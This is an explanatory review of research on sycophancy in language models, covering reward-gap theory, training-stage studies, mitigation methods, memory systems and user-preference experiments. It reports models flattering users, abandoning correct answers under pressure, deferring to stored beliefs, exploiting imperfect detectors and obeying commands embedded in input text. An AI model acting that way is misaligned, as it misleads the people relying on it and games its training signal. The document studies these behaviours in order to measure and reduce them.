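In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first over the second. Shapira and colleagues proved that if this model fits the raters' choices exactly, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters pick the agreeing one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't affect this gap. A gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time.

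A reward model with this gap has estimated the raters' preferences correctly. It minimizes its log loss on the comparisons by predicting the raters' 62%, which gives a loss of about 0.66 nats per comparison. A reward model without the gap would predict 50% and have a loss of 0.69. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would therefore not remove the bias. Neither would balancing the data between, say, users who doubt climate change and users who don't, because the raters favor whichever view the user has expressed.

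Optimization can then make the model agree more often than raters prefer. In the first row of the table above, raters chose agreement 62% of the time. The model matches that rate at β = 1 but agrees 98% of the time at β = 8.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a positive average gap. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average gap in log-odds is about −0.09 because the rare losses are so large. Very weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement. With stronger optimization, at β = 2, a model that initially agreed 50% of the time would end up agreeing 67% of the time, because training nearly eliminates the dangerous answers and makes the flattering ones more common. A developer who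 checks only the average gap could therefore wrongly predict that training will reduce agreement.

Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is still positive if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's error:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds for agreement − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The error ε is the average difference between the true and predicted choice probabilities on these pairs. All of these probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the error is 2 percentage points, δ is 0.1, and the average log-odds are 0.5, the gap must be at least 0.28.

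### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derived a change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They require that the model agree with false claims no more often than the starting model did. Among all models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim, where

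λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

When all agreeing answers have the same reward and all corrections share another, λ equals the reward gap. In the first example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of agreeing answers brings agreement back down from 73% to 50%. In the example with dangerous answers, λ is about 0.35 at β = 2, even though the average gap is negative.

The penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a vague one. It also returns agreement only to its starting level. A model that started out agreeing with half of all false claims would still agree with half of them.

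Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. It keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement may still rise on some prompts. Both versions require recognizing false claims and detecting agreement, and agreement is difficult to detect when users only imply their views. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

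Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their minimal correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Neither their work nor that experiment shows that the minimal correction preserves the other benefits of preference training better than a cruder penalty would.

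### Testing the reward gap

The theory does not establish how often real reward models favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from sources including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken view or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with the model instructed to agree with the user and 64 with it instructed to correct the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had a higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one.

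They then applied best-of-N selection to an instruction-tuned model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. They had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, so the measurements carried over between models to some extent. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

These tests give more direct evidence of how the reward affects behavior than of how raters' preferences affect the reward, since Shapira and colleagues collected no new human comparisons. The models also answered under explicit instructions to agree or correct, and their spontaneous answers may receive different rewards. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity and over-optimization of the reward could change the predicted effect.

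### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues had noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that the stages before preference training are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open model families after each stage of training, including preference training with DPO or a close variant.

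| Sycophancy score (%) | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agreeing with a user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Validating users in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
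| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, it lowered the score or left it unchanged. The largest increase in opinion agreement after preference training was 11.7 points, for Olmo 3. It came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not use raters.

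Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. On average, fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. But in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated it more strongly than the rejected ones, as we would expect if raters favor agreement.

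These results limit how much of a model's sycophancy preference training can explain. They are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which concerns only the change from a starting model. If a model already agrees with 92% of users' opinions, that rate has little room to rise. A reward gap of 0.5 with β = 2 would raise it only to about 97%. Scores should fall when the reward favors correction, as it did on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts.

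Human preferences may also have entered the fine-tuning data indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models, which had gone through preference training, wrote much of it. The models in all three families are small, so the pattern may differ in the largest models.

Part of the disagreement about base models comes from treating two behaviors as one. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured both whether a suggestion changed the model's answer and how far it moved the model's probabilities. The second measure matters because post-training makes models much more confident, so a model may change fewer answers even when suggestions move its probabilities just as far.

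When a claim came before the question, every base model already shifted its answer further toward the claim if it came from a professor than if it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. The released models ranked suggestions in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases, covering ten such comparisons across five model families and four datasets. A model that predicts text should behave roughly this way, because an expert's stated answer is good evidence of what a text will say next. But a sentence that listed an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

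Models' tendency to give in during a conversation had a different origin. When a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative answer, the base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user's objection named a wrong option, the post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

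This behavior had appeared by the end of fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew at every stage in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues' base models gave up correct answers far more often, but those models faced rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, and a language model graded their free-form replies. Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of single answer letters, so their results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

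### Raters who share the mistake

Raters may favor agreement because it seems supportive or polite, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause matters most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since the rater then necessarily shares the user's mistake. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results from this arrangement and that researchers have studied it too little. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts, so the GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture.

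Using independent raters does not eliminate sycophancy. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' test were judging replies to someone else's mistake, and they still sometimes chose the reply that agreed with it. They may have shared the user's misconceptions, or the replies may have convinced them.

The comparison data offer only weak evidence about the conjecture. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers in their own conversations, while the hh-rlhf raters were instructed to choose as if they had written the request. The bias toward agreeing with mistaken moral claims was much larger in Chatbot Arena than in hh-rlhf, but the bias toward agreeing with contested factual claims was slightly smaller (7.8 points against 9.8). The two collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. A proper test would have users and independent raters compare the same answers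 to the same prompts.

### Is sycophancy inevitable?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that sycophancy is inherent in training on positive preferences and that no amount of preference data can remove it. What makes an answer better depends on the user's knowledge, purpose and situation, which comparisons cannot fully capture. Answers people like tend to agree with them, and agreement is a simple trait, so a model learns it as a substitute for quality. Errors such as false statements are easier to specify and check than what makes an answer better. Cheng therefore recommends training on what people reject wherever possible, but concedes that helpfulness and tone may still require positive preferences.

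Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports the point about data, as long as the additional comparisons come from equally biased raters. It does not support the claim that the bias is unavoidable, because the reward gap can be negative. On the 60 to 70% of their prompts where the reward did not favor agreement, reward models trained on ordinary preference data had evidently learned to score correction at least as highly as agreement. For mistaken moral claims, raters in Community Alignment also slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

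Cheng claims that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than other models. Cheng reports no new experiments and cites Sharma and colleagues, but their main results do not show this. In their tests, GPT-4 was best at resisting answers that users suggested, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

Negative feedback can carry the same bias, since a user who dislikes being corrected can give the correction a thumbs-down. So can written rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the model instructed the grader to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which is the kind of prohibition Cheng recommends.

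Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on an AI grader's scores. They picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement. For each value, they trained one copy with a grader that favored it and another with a grader that favored its opposite. Unjustified agreement averaged 39.9% when the grader favored the value and 36.9% when it favored the opposite. With 20 values chosen at random, unjustified agreement was higher under the first grader for some values and under the second for others.

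## What does it cost to make a model less sycophantic?

Making a model less sycophantic can make it less accurate on ordinary questions, less responsive to users who are right, or less popular. The first two are losses of capability. Lower popularity is closer to a worse score on the training objective, because preference training rewards what raters approve of.

### Training a model to ignore hints

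In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the correct answer. This method requires questions with known answers. Consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues studied in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), works without them. The developer records the model's answer to a question, then adds a hint in which the user favors a wrong answer, and trains the model to give its original answer.

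One version applies the usual log loss to the recorded answer. Another trains the model's internal activity on the hinted prompt to match its activity on the plain one, without using the answer. In a preliminary test on a 2-billion-parameter model, Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activity directly into the model as it read the hinted prompt. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%.

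They tested the trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used questions with a wrong hint to measure sycophancy and the same questions without a hint to measure ability. For comparison, they trained other copies with DPO, which rewarded the unhinted answer over the hinted one, and with fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older, weaker model.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B: avoided the wrong hint (%) | Gemma 3 27B: MMLU (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoided the wrong hint (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: MMLU (%) |
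|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Consistent answers | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Consistent activity | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Answers from an older model | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |

Gemma became much less sycophantic without losing accuracy. Gemini already resisted most hints, so it had less room to improve. It lost 1.2 points on MMLU with consistent answers and 2.5 with consistent activity.

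After training on the older model's answers, Gemini scored 24 points lower on MMLU and chose the suggested answer more often than before. Some of that increase may reflect lost knowledge, because the test counts every choice of the suggested answer as sycophantic, including ordinary mistakes. Gemma 3 27B lost less than 2 points on MMLU, and the earlier Gemma 2 27B lost none. A developer who measured only Gemini's final accuracy could easily blame the attempt to reduce sycophancy for a loss that came from copying a weaker model.

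These tests leave out users who are right. Every hint favored a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all suggestions would get the best possible sycophancy score, and its accuracy on questions without hints would not change. Consistency training also teaches a model to repeat its own mistakes, since the target is whatever the model answered without the hint. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much.

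### Steering during use and during training

Developers can also reduce sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, finds a direction in that activity for a trait such as sycophancy by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. Subtracting this direction while the model writes weakens the trait. The subtraction also changes the model's activity on questions where nobody has expressed an opinion, and Chen and colleagues found that it could lower MMLU scores.

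They got better results by adding the sycophantic direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterward. Some training data push a model toward sycophancy, and if the added direction already supplies that push, training changes the weights less. This method preserved MMLU scores better than steering during use, but it is meant to stop a model from acquiring the trait in that round of training, so a model that is already sycophantic needs another remedy.

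### When the user is right

What a user says is often good evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own answer a 70% chance of being right. The user, who gets such questions right 80% of the time, prefers the other answer. If the two judgments are independent, the odds in favor of the user's answer are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.7

which is a probability of 63%, so the model should switch. If the user were right only 60% of the time, the probability would be 39% and the model should keep its answer. A model trained never to switch gets the first case wrong.

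Even an objection that contains no information can help by giving the model a chance to check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If *a* is the model's initial accuracy, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, the objection changes its accuracy by

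(1 − a)c − ak

The objection therefore helps when *a* is below c/(c + k). The results depended heavily on how much the model could write before giving its final answer:

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
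| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC (school science) | 1,024 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned more right answers but ended up more accurate. A version that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test that counts only abandoned right answers, but it would miss the 5.7-point gain in accuracy. OLMo 2 started with 76.6% of the science questions right, above its break-even point of 74.2%, so reconsidering lowered its estimated accuracy, though the loss is too small to distinguish from zero.

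Lee then tried to steer Qwen3-4B away from caving in. At one setting, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Overall accuracy did not change. Lee also used a classifier to judge each answer and steered the model to keep the ones judged right. Some versions also steered it to change the rest. The classifier was not reliable enough, and accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, it rose by 6.9 points.

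Those steering tests made the model answer without reasoning. Lee's other results suggest that caving in and correcting are easier to separate when a model can finish its reasoning, so steering might work better then. In the one steering test that allowed reasoning, on OLMo 2 with replies of up to 256 tokens, steering had no more effect than a random direction.

### Evidence and pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested separately how models respond to unsupported pushback and to evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason. When its first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. A good model should rarely change its answer in the first case and usually change it in the second.

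They used DPO to train copies of four open models either to resist pressure alone or to resist pressure and accept evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Test | Resistance only: yielding | Resistance only: updating | Both goals: yielding | Both goals: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
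| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (math problems) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, training the model only to resist pressure did more harm to its use of evidence than it did good. Adding examples of justified changes of mind removed that harm and still reduced yielding to pressure by 26 points. But on the math problems, the same combination made the model yield more often.

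Results for the other models were also mixed. Across all models, training on both goals reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of updating in ten of the 16 combinations of model and test. Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training, yielded more on all four tests after training meant only to make it resist. Ma and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they used steering and when they replaced DPO with fine-tuning on the preferred answers, a method close to Wei's.

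The trade-off also appears in much larger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models on difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a claim that contradicted the model's initial answer and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half the cases, the initial answer was wrong and the claim was right.

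Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was therefore only slightly more likely to adopt an answer from a textbook than a user's unsupported opinion. A test of sycophancy alone would not show this, and Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5.

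Part of this contrast could come from how readily each model changes its initial answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after adding instructions to resist sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to follow other sources. Across the four models, the drop in following the user and the drop in following other sources were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is perfect).

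These researchers doubt that models agree with false claims mainly to please the reader. When they told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false claim had about the same effect as when the user would see it. This finding is compatible with a biased reward, because preference training could teach a model to give too much weight to what users say, no matter who reads the answer.

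They also looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller open models. They used only examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, then set those weights to zero. Sycophancy fell, and scores on reading, factual knowledge and coding hardly changed. But the models also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source gave them the right one. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they used different examples of sycophancy. This suggests that the two mechanisms are related but not identical.

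Ordinary benchmarks missed the damage because their questions don't include a source that disagrees with the model.

### Memories about the user

Chatbots increasingly store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. These memories can cause sycophancy even when they are true. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions for which the stored memories were accurate and relevant. A model answered 96.0% of these questions correctly without the memories and 77.3% with them. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages suggest a test of about 75 questions. All of them came from benchmarks designed to detect misuse of memory, so the effect is probably much smaller in ordinary conversations.

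In one of their examples, the model has a stored memory that the user is a cardiologist. It should use this fact to explain a new treatment guideline in technical language. But if the user prefers one treatment and the patient's data favor another, the user's profession is no reason to recommend the treatment the user prefers. Deleting the memory would prevent this mistake but would also make the explanation worse.

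*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by filtering memories according to how similar their wording was to the user's question. As the similarity threshold rose from 0 to 60%, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% of cases. But failures to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, because at 60% the filter removed nearly every memory, useful or not. When a language model chose the memories instead, failures to make full use of helpful ones rose less, from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely fell.

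The benchmark exaggerates how often sycophancy occurs in normal use. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that make models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers deferred to the user's stored beliefs. The comparison between models is more informative:

| Model | Sycophancy failures (%) | Failures to use helpful memories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 53.0 |
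| GPT-5.2 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 4.0 |

GPT-5.2 did better than the older GPT-4o on both measures, so a more capable model can be less sycophantic without ignoring more of what it knows about the user. But capability did not guarantee this, since Gemini 3 Pro used helpful memories almost perfectly and still failed every sycophancy case. Across the 18 models in the study, the two failure rates were only weakly related.

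Memory systems can also cause sycophancy by storing too little. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief and then asked GPT-5.2 a related question in a new session. When GPT-5.2 had the whole earlier conversation, it abandoned 5.7% of its correct answers to moral questions in favor of the user's view. When it had only the short notes extracted by one popular memory system, it abandoned 41.2%. The notes recorded the user's belief but often left out the assistant's objections.

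Notes about users who were right had the opposite effect, correcting 72–87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions and 38–43% of those to science questions. A system that discarded every opinion would lose these corrections. Bensal and colleagues instead kept the assistant's side of the conversation, or stored a summary of the whole exchange. Both changes gave the model more information about the conversation, and both substantially reduced sycophancy. They caused no measured loss of capability, and the system recalled facts at least as well as the standard memory systems did.

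### What users think of a model that disagrees

Making a model less sycophantic may be unwelcome even if it doesn't reduce its accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. On average, the models approved of that person's actions in 51% of cases.

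They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot did not.

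They also rated the quality of the chatbot's answers about 0.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to use it again about 0.6 points higher. In all three experiments, quality ratings were roughly 9–15% higher for sycophantic replies. Training on such ratings would give a more critical model less reward, although the criticism seems to have done people some good. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

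The experiments probably overstate how much approval a careful developer would have to give up. They compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so they do not show how people would rate a model that was sympathetic but declined to take sides. They also measured what participants said they would do after one conversation, not whether the participants came back.

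In a similar experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were more interested in using it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. Jason Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean-language essay, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees").

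The result suggests that the ratings developers collect depend on the question they ask, since a question about enjoyment would favor the validating chatbot and a question about learning would favor the one that disagreed. But people who feel they have learned more don't necessarily make better decisions, and a single conversation can't show whether people come to value a challenging chatbot over time. The topic may also matter. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues.

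Delivering criticism warmly may not make it more acceptable. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, humanlike style and a neutral, machinelike one. People favored replies that endorsed them, but the style had no significant effect on how they rated a reply's quality or whether they wanted to return.

Training a model to be warm can also change what it says. *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) found that models fine-tuned for warmth made more errors and agreed with more false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues kept the verdict of each reply fixed and changed only its style, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the verdict will stay the same. A developer who trains for a kinder tone therefore has to check separately that the model still corrects people.

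## How can a failure of the objective be told from an ordinary mistake?

When a model chooses a wrong answer that the user suggested, it may be deferring to the user or it may not know the right answer, and a single output rarely shows which. The difference matters because better training or more data would fix some failures but not others. To tell them apart, researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the size of the model or the wording of the prompt, and see how the failure rate changes.

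### Making the model larger

As a model grows and fits its training text better, ordinary mistakes should become rarer while myths from the text become more common.

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to look for imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, in 38 categories. They tested the first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful.

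The best combination of model and prompt was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was truthful on 17 percentage points fewer questions than one 60 times smaller. GPT-3 showed the same pattern:

| GPT-3 parameters | True and informative (%) | False and informative (%) | Uninformative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
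| 350 million | 14.2 | 58.5 | 27.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3 | 67.0 | 13.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3 | 76.2 | 4.5 |
| 175 billion | 18.2 | 79.4 | 2.4 |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you get seven years of bad luck. Many of the smallest model's true answers were similarly uninformative. Answers that were both true and informative also became slightly more common as the models got larger. A better fit to the training text could well increase both myths and informative true answers, because people write down both the myths and the corrections, and a model that learns to address the question will produce more of each.

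GPT-3's failures had guided the choice of questions, so confusing wording might have caused the wrong answers. Lin and colleagues checked this by changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these control questions in every model family. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, and GPT-Neo/J got worse with size on the original questions even though nobody had selected questions that it failed. Wording is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a weakness related to the questions' meaning is harder to rule out.

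These results date from 2021. Lin and colleagues report that truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes in three newer series: Anthropic's, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their developers had also changed the training data or method. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily for quality, and OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences. Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if they always had a prompt encouraging honesty, and without that training its models still became less truthful with size.

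*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models score close to humans on the 2025 two-choice version of the test. But a model could improve its score by learning what correct answers look like, without becoming any less likely to repeat misconceptions elsewhere. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it labeled answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy. The number of negations helped most, as one would expect in a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often a denial.

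Some failures grow with size for reasons other than imitation. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which larger models do worse. They awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions and proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example of the failure | Winning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the instructions | Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the model writes "fonder" | 4 |
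| The model imitates flaws in its training text | It rejects a valid inference that people often get wrong | 1 |
| The model solves an easier task instead | Asked what a beagle is not, it picks "dog" | 4 |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | After examples in which every good bet won, it approves a bad bet that happened to win | 2 |

The beagle question shows how an ordinary mistake can become more common as models get larger. A small model answers at random and is right half the time. A larger one has learned what a beagle is but doesn't account for the "not", so it is usually wrong. A still larger one may get both right. Someone who tested only the first two models might conclude that the training objective rewards the error.

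Several of the prize-winning trends later reversed. When Google researchers tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks, performance began to recover on seven. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of those seven, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on the altered quotations but solved the logic problems almost perfectly.

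The logic problems were the only winning task that McKenzie and colleagues had attributed to imitation. Either that diagnosis was wrong, or the larger models had learned to recognize when a text calls for valid reasoning. The task was also flawed, because the correct answer was always "yes" and a model with a general tendency to answer "no" would fail every problem.

Performance can also improve at first and then decline. In another task, models had to copy or capitalize sentences without obeying commands inside them. They improved up to about 10²¹ training operations, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they should have ignored. A trend over a few model sizes is weak evidence on its own.

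Researchers also need to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data. McKenzie and colleagues cite a finding that a model ten times larger memorized about 19% more of the training data. Adding new text from the same sources should reduce the model's dependence on single documents.

### Pursuing the objective harder

A developer can also keep the same model and optimize it more strongly by training for longer, weakening the KL penalty, or raising N in best-of-N selection. Behavior that the objective rewards should then become more common, and ordinary mistakes rarer.

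Best-of-N selection is the cleanest version of this test because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so any systematic change in the output must come from the reward. In Shapira and colleagues' test, sycophancy rose only on prompts where the reward favored agreement. An average over all prompts could have hidden this pattern.

The test shows which answers the reward model scores highly, but raters may not prefer the same ones. Picking the highest-scoring of thousands of answers also tends to select ones that the reward model overrates. A developer could check by asking raters to compare the selected answers with ordinary ones. If the raters also prefer the sycophantic answers, the reward model has estimated their preferences correctly. If they don't, the reward model has made an ordinary mistake, and more comparisons should help.

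Longer training can also mislead researchers, because the training loss keeps falling even when overfitting is making the model a worse estimator, as in the *FictionalQA* experiments. Researchers should judge progress by the loss on text the model has not trained on.

Even then, the trend may not be simple. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic models at 15 points during training, up to 400 billion tokens. Performance on some tasks got worse as training continued, and the direction of change on the same task could differ between small and large models.

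### Changing the data

Nobody knows exactly how often each misconception occurs in web text, so in most studies researchers can only assume that a model's false answer reflects the data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by generating the training text. Each of 5,000 math problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

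A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. With the false rule, the models came close to this, showing no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 48.8%, and models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of such problems, gave it between 49% and 51%.

The output also changed with how often the false rule appeared. The models assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 72% of test pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. A perfect estimator would favor the more common solution in nearly every pair, so these models were still somewhat short of optimal.

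Random errors did worse. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, and the models with billions of parameters gave it about 55%. A model can learn a false rule and apply it to any problem, but it cannot predict a random error from the problem. Krestnikov had suspected that training favors whichever set of answers has the shorter description, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not. In one unexplained exception, the correct solution got 55.6% when a false rule affected only the first multiplication in a problem.

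Krestnikov also found a flaw in a common test for such preferences, which checks whether the model gives the truth a higher probability than one particular falsehood. Suppose half of the texts state the truth and the other half are split equally among ten falsehoods. A model that copies these frequencies gives the truth 50% and each falsehood 5%. It passes every such comparison, yet half of its sampled answers are false. In one experiment with very small models, going from one false rule to two raised the pass rate from 47% to 79%, while the correct solution's share of the probability stayed at 48%.

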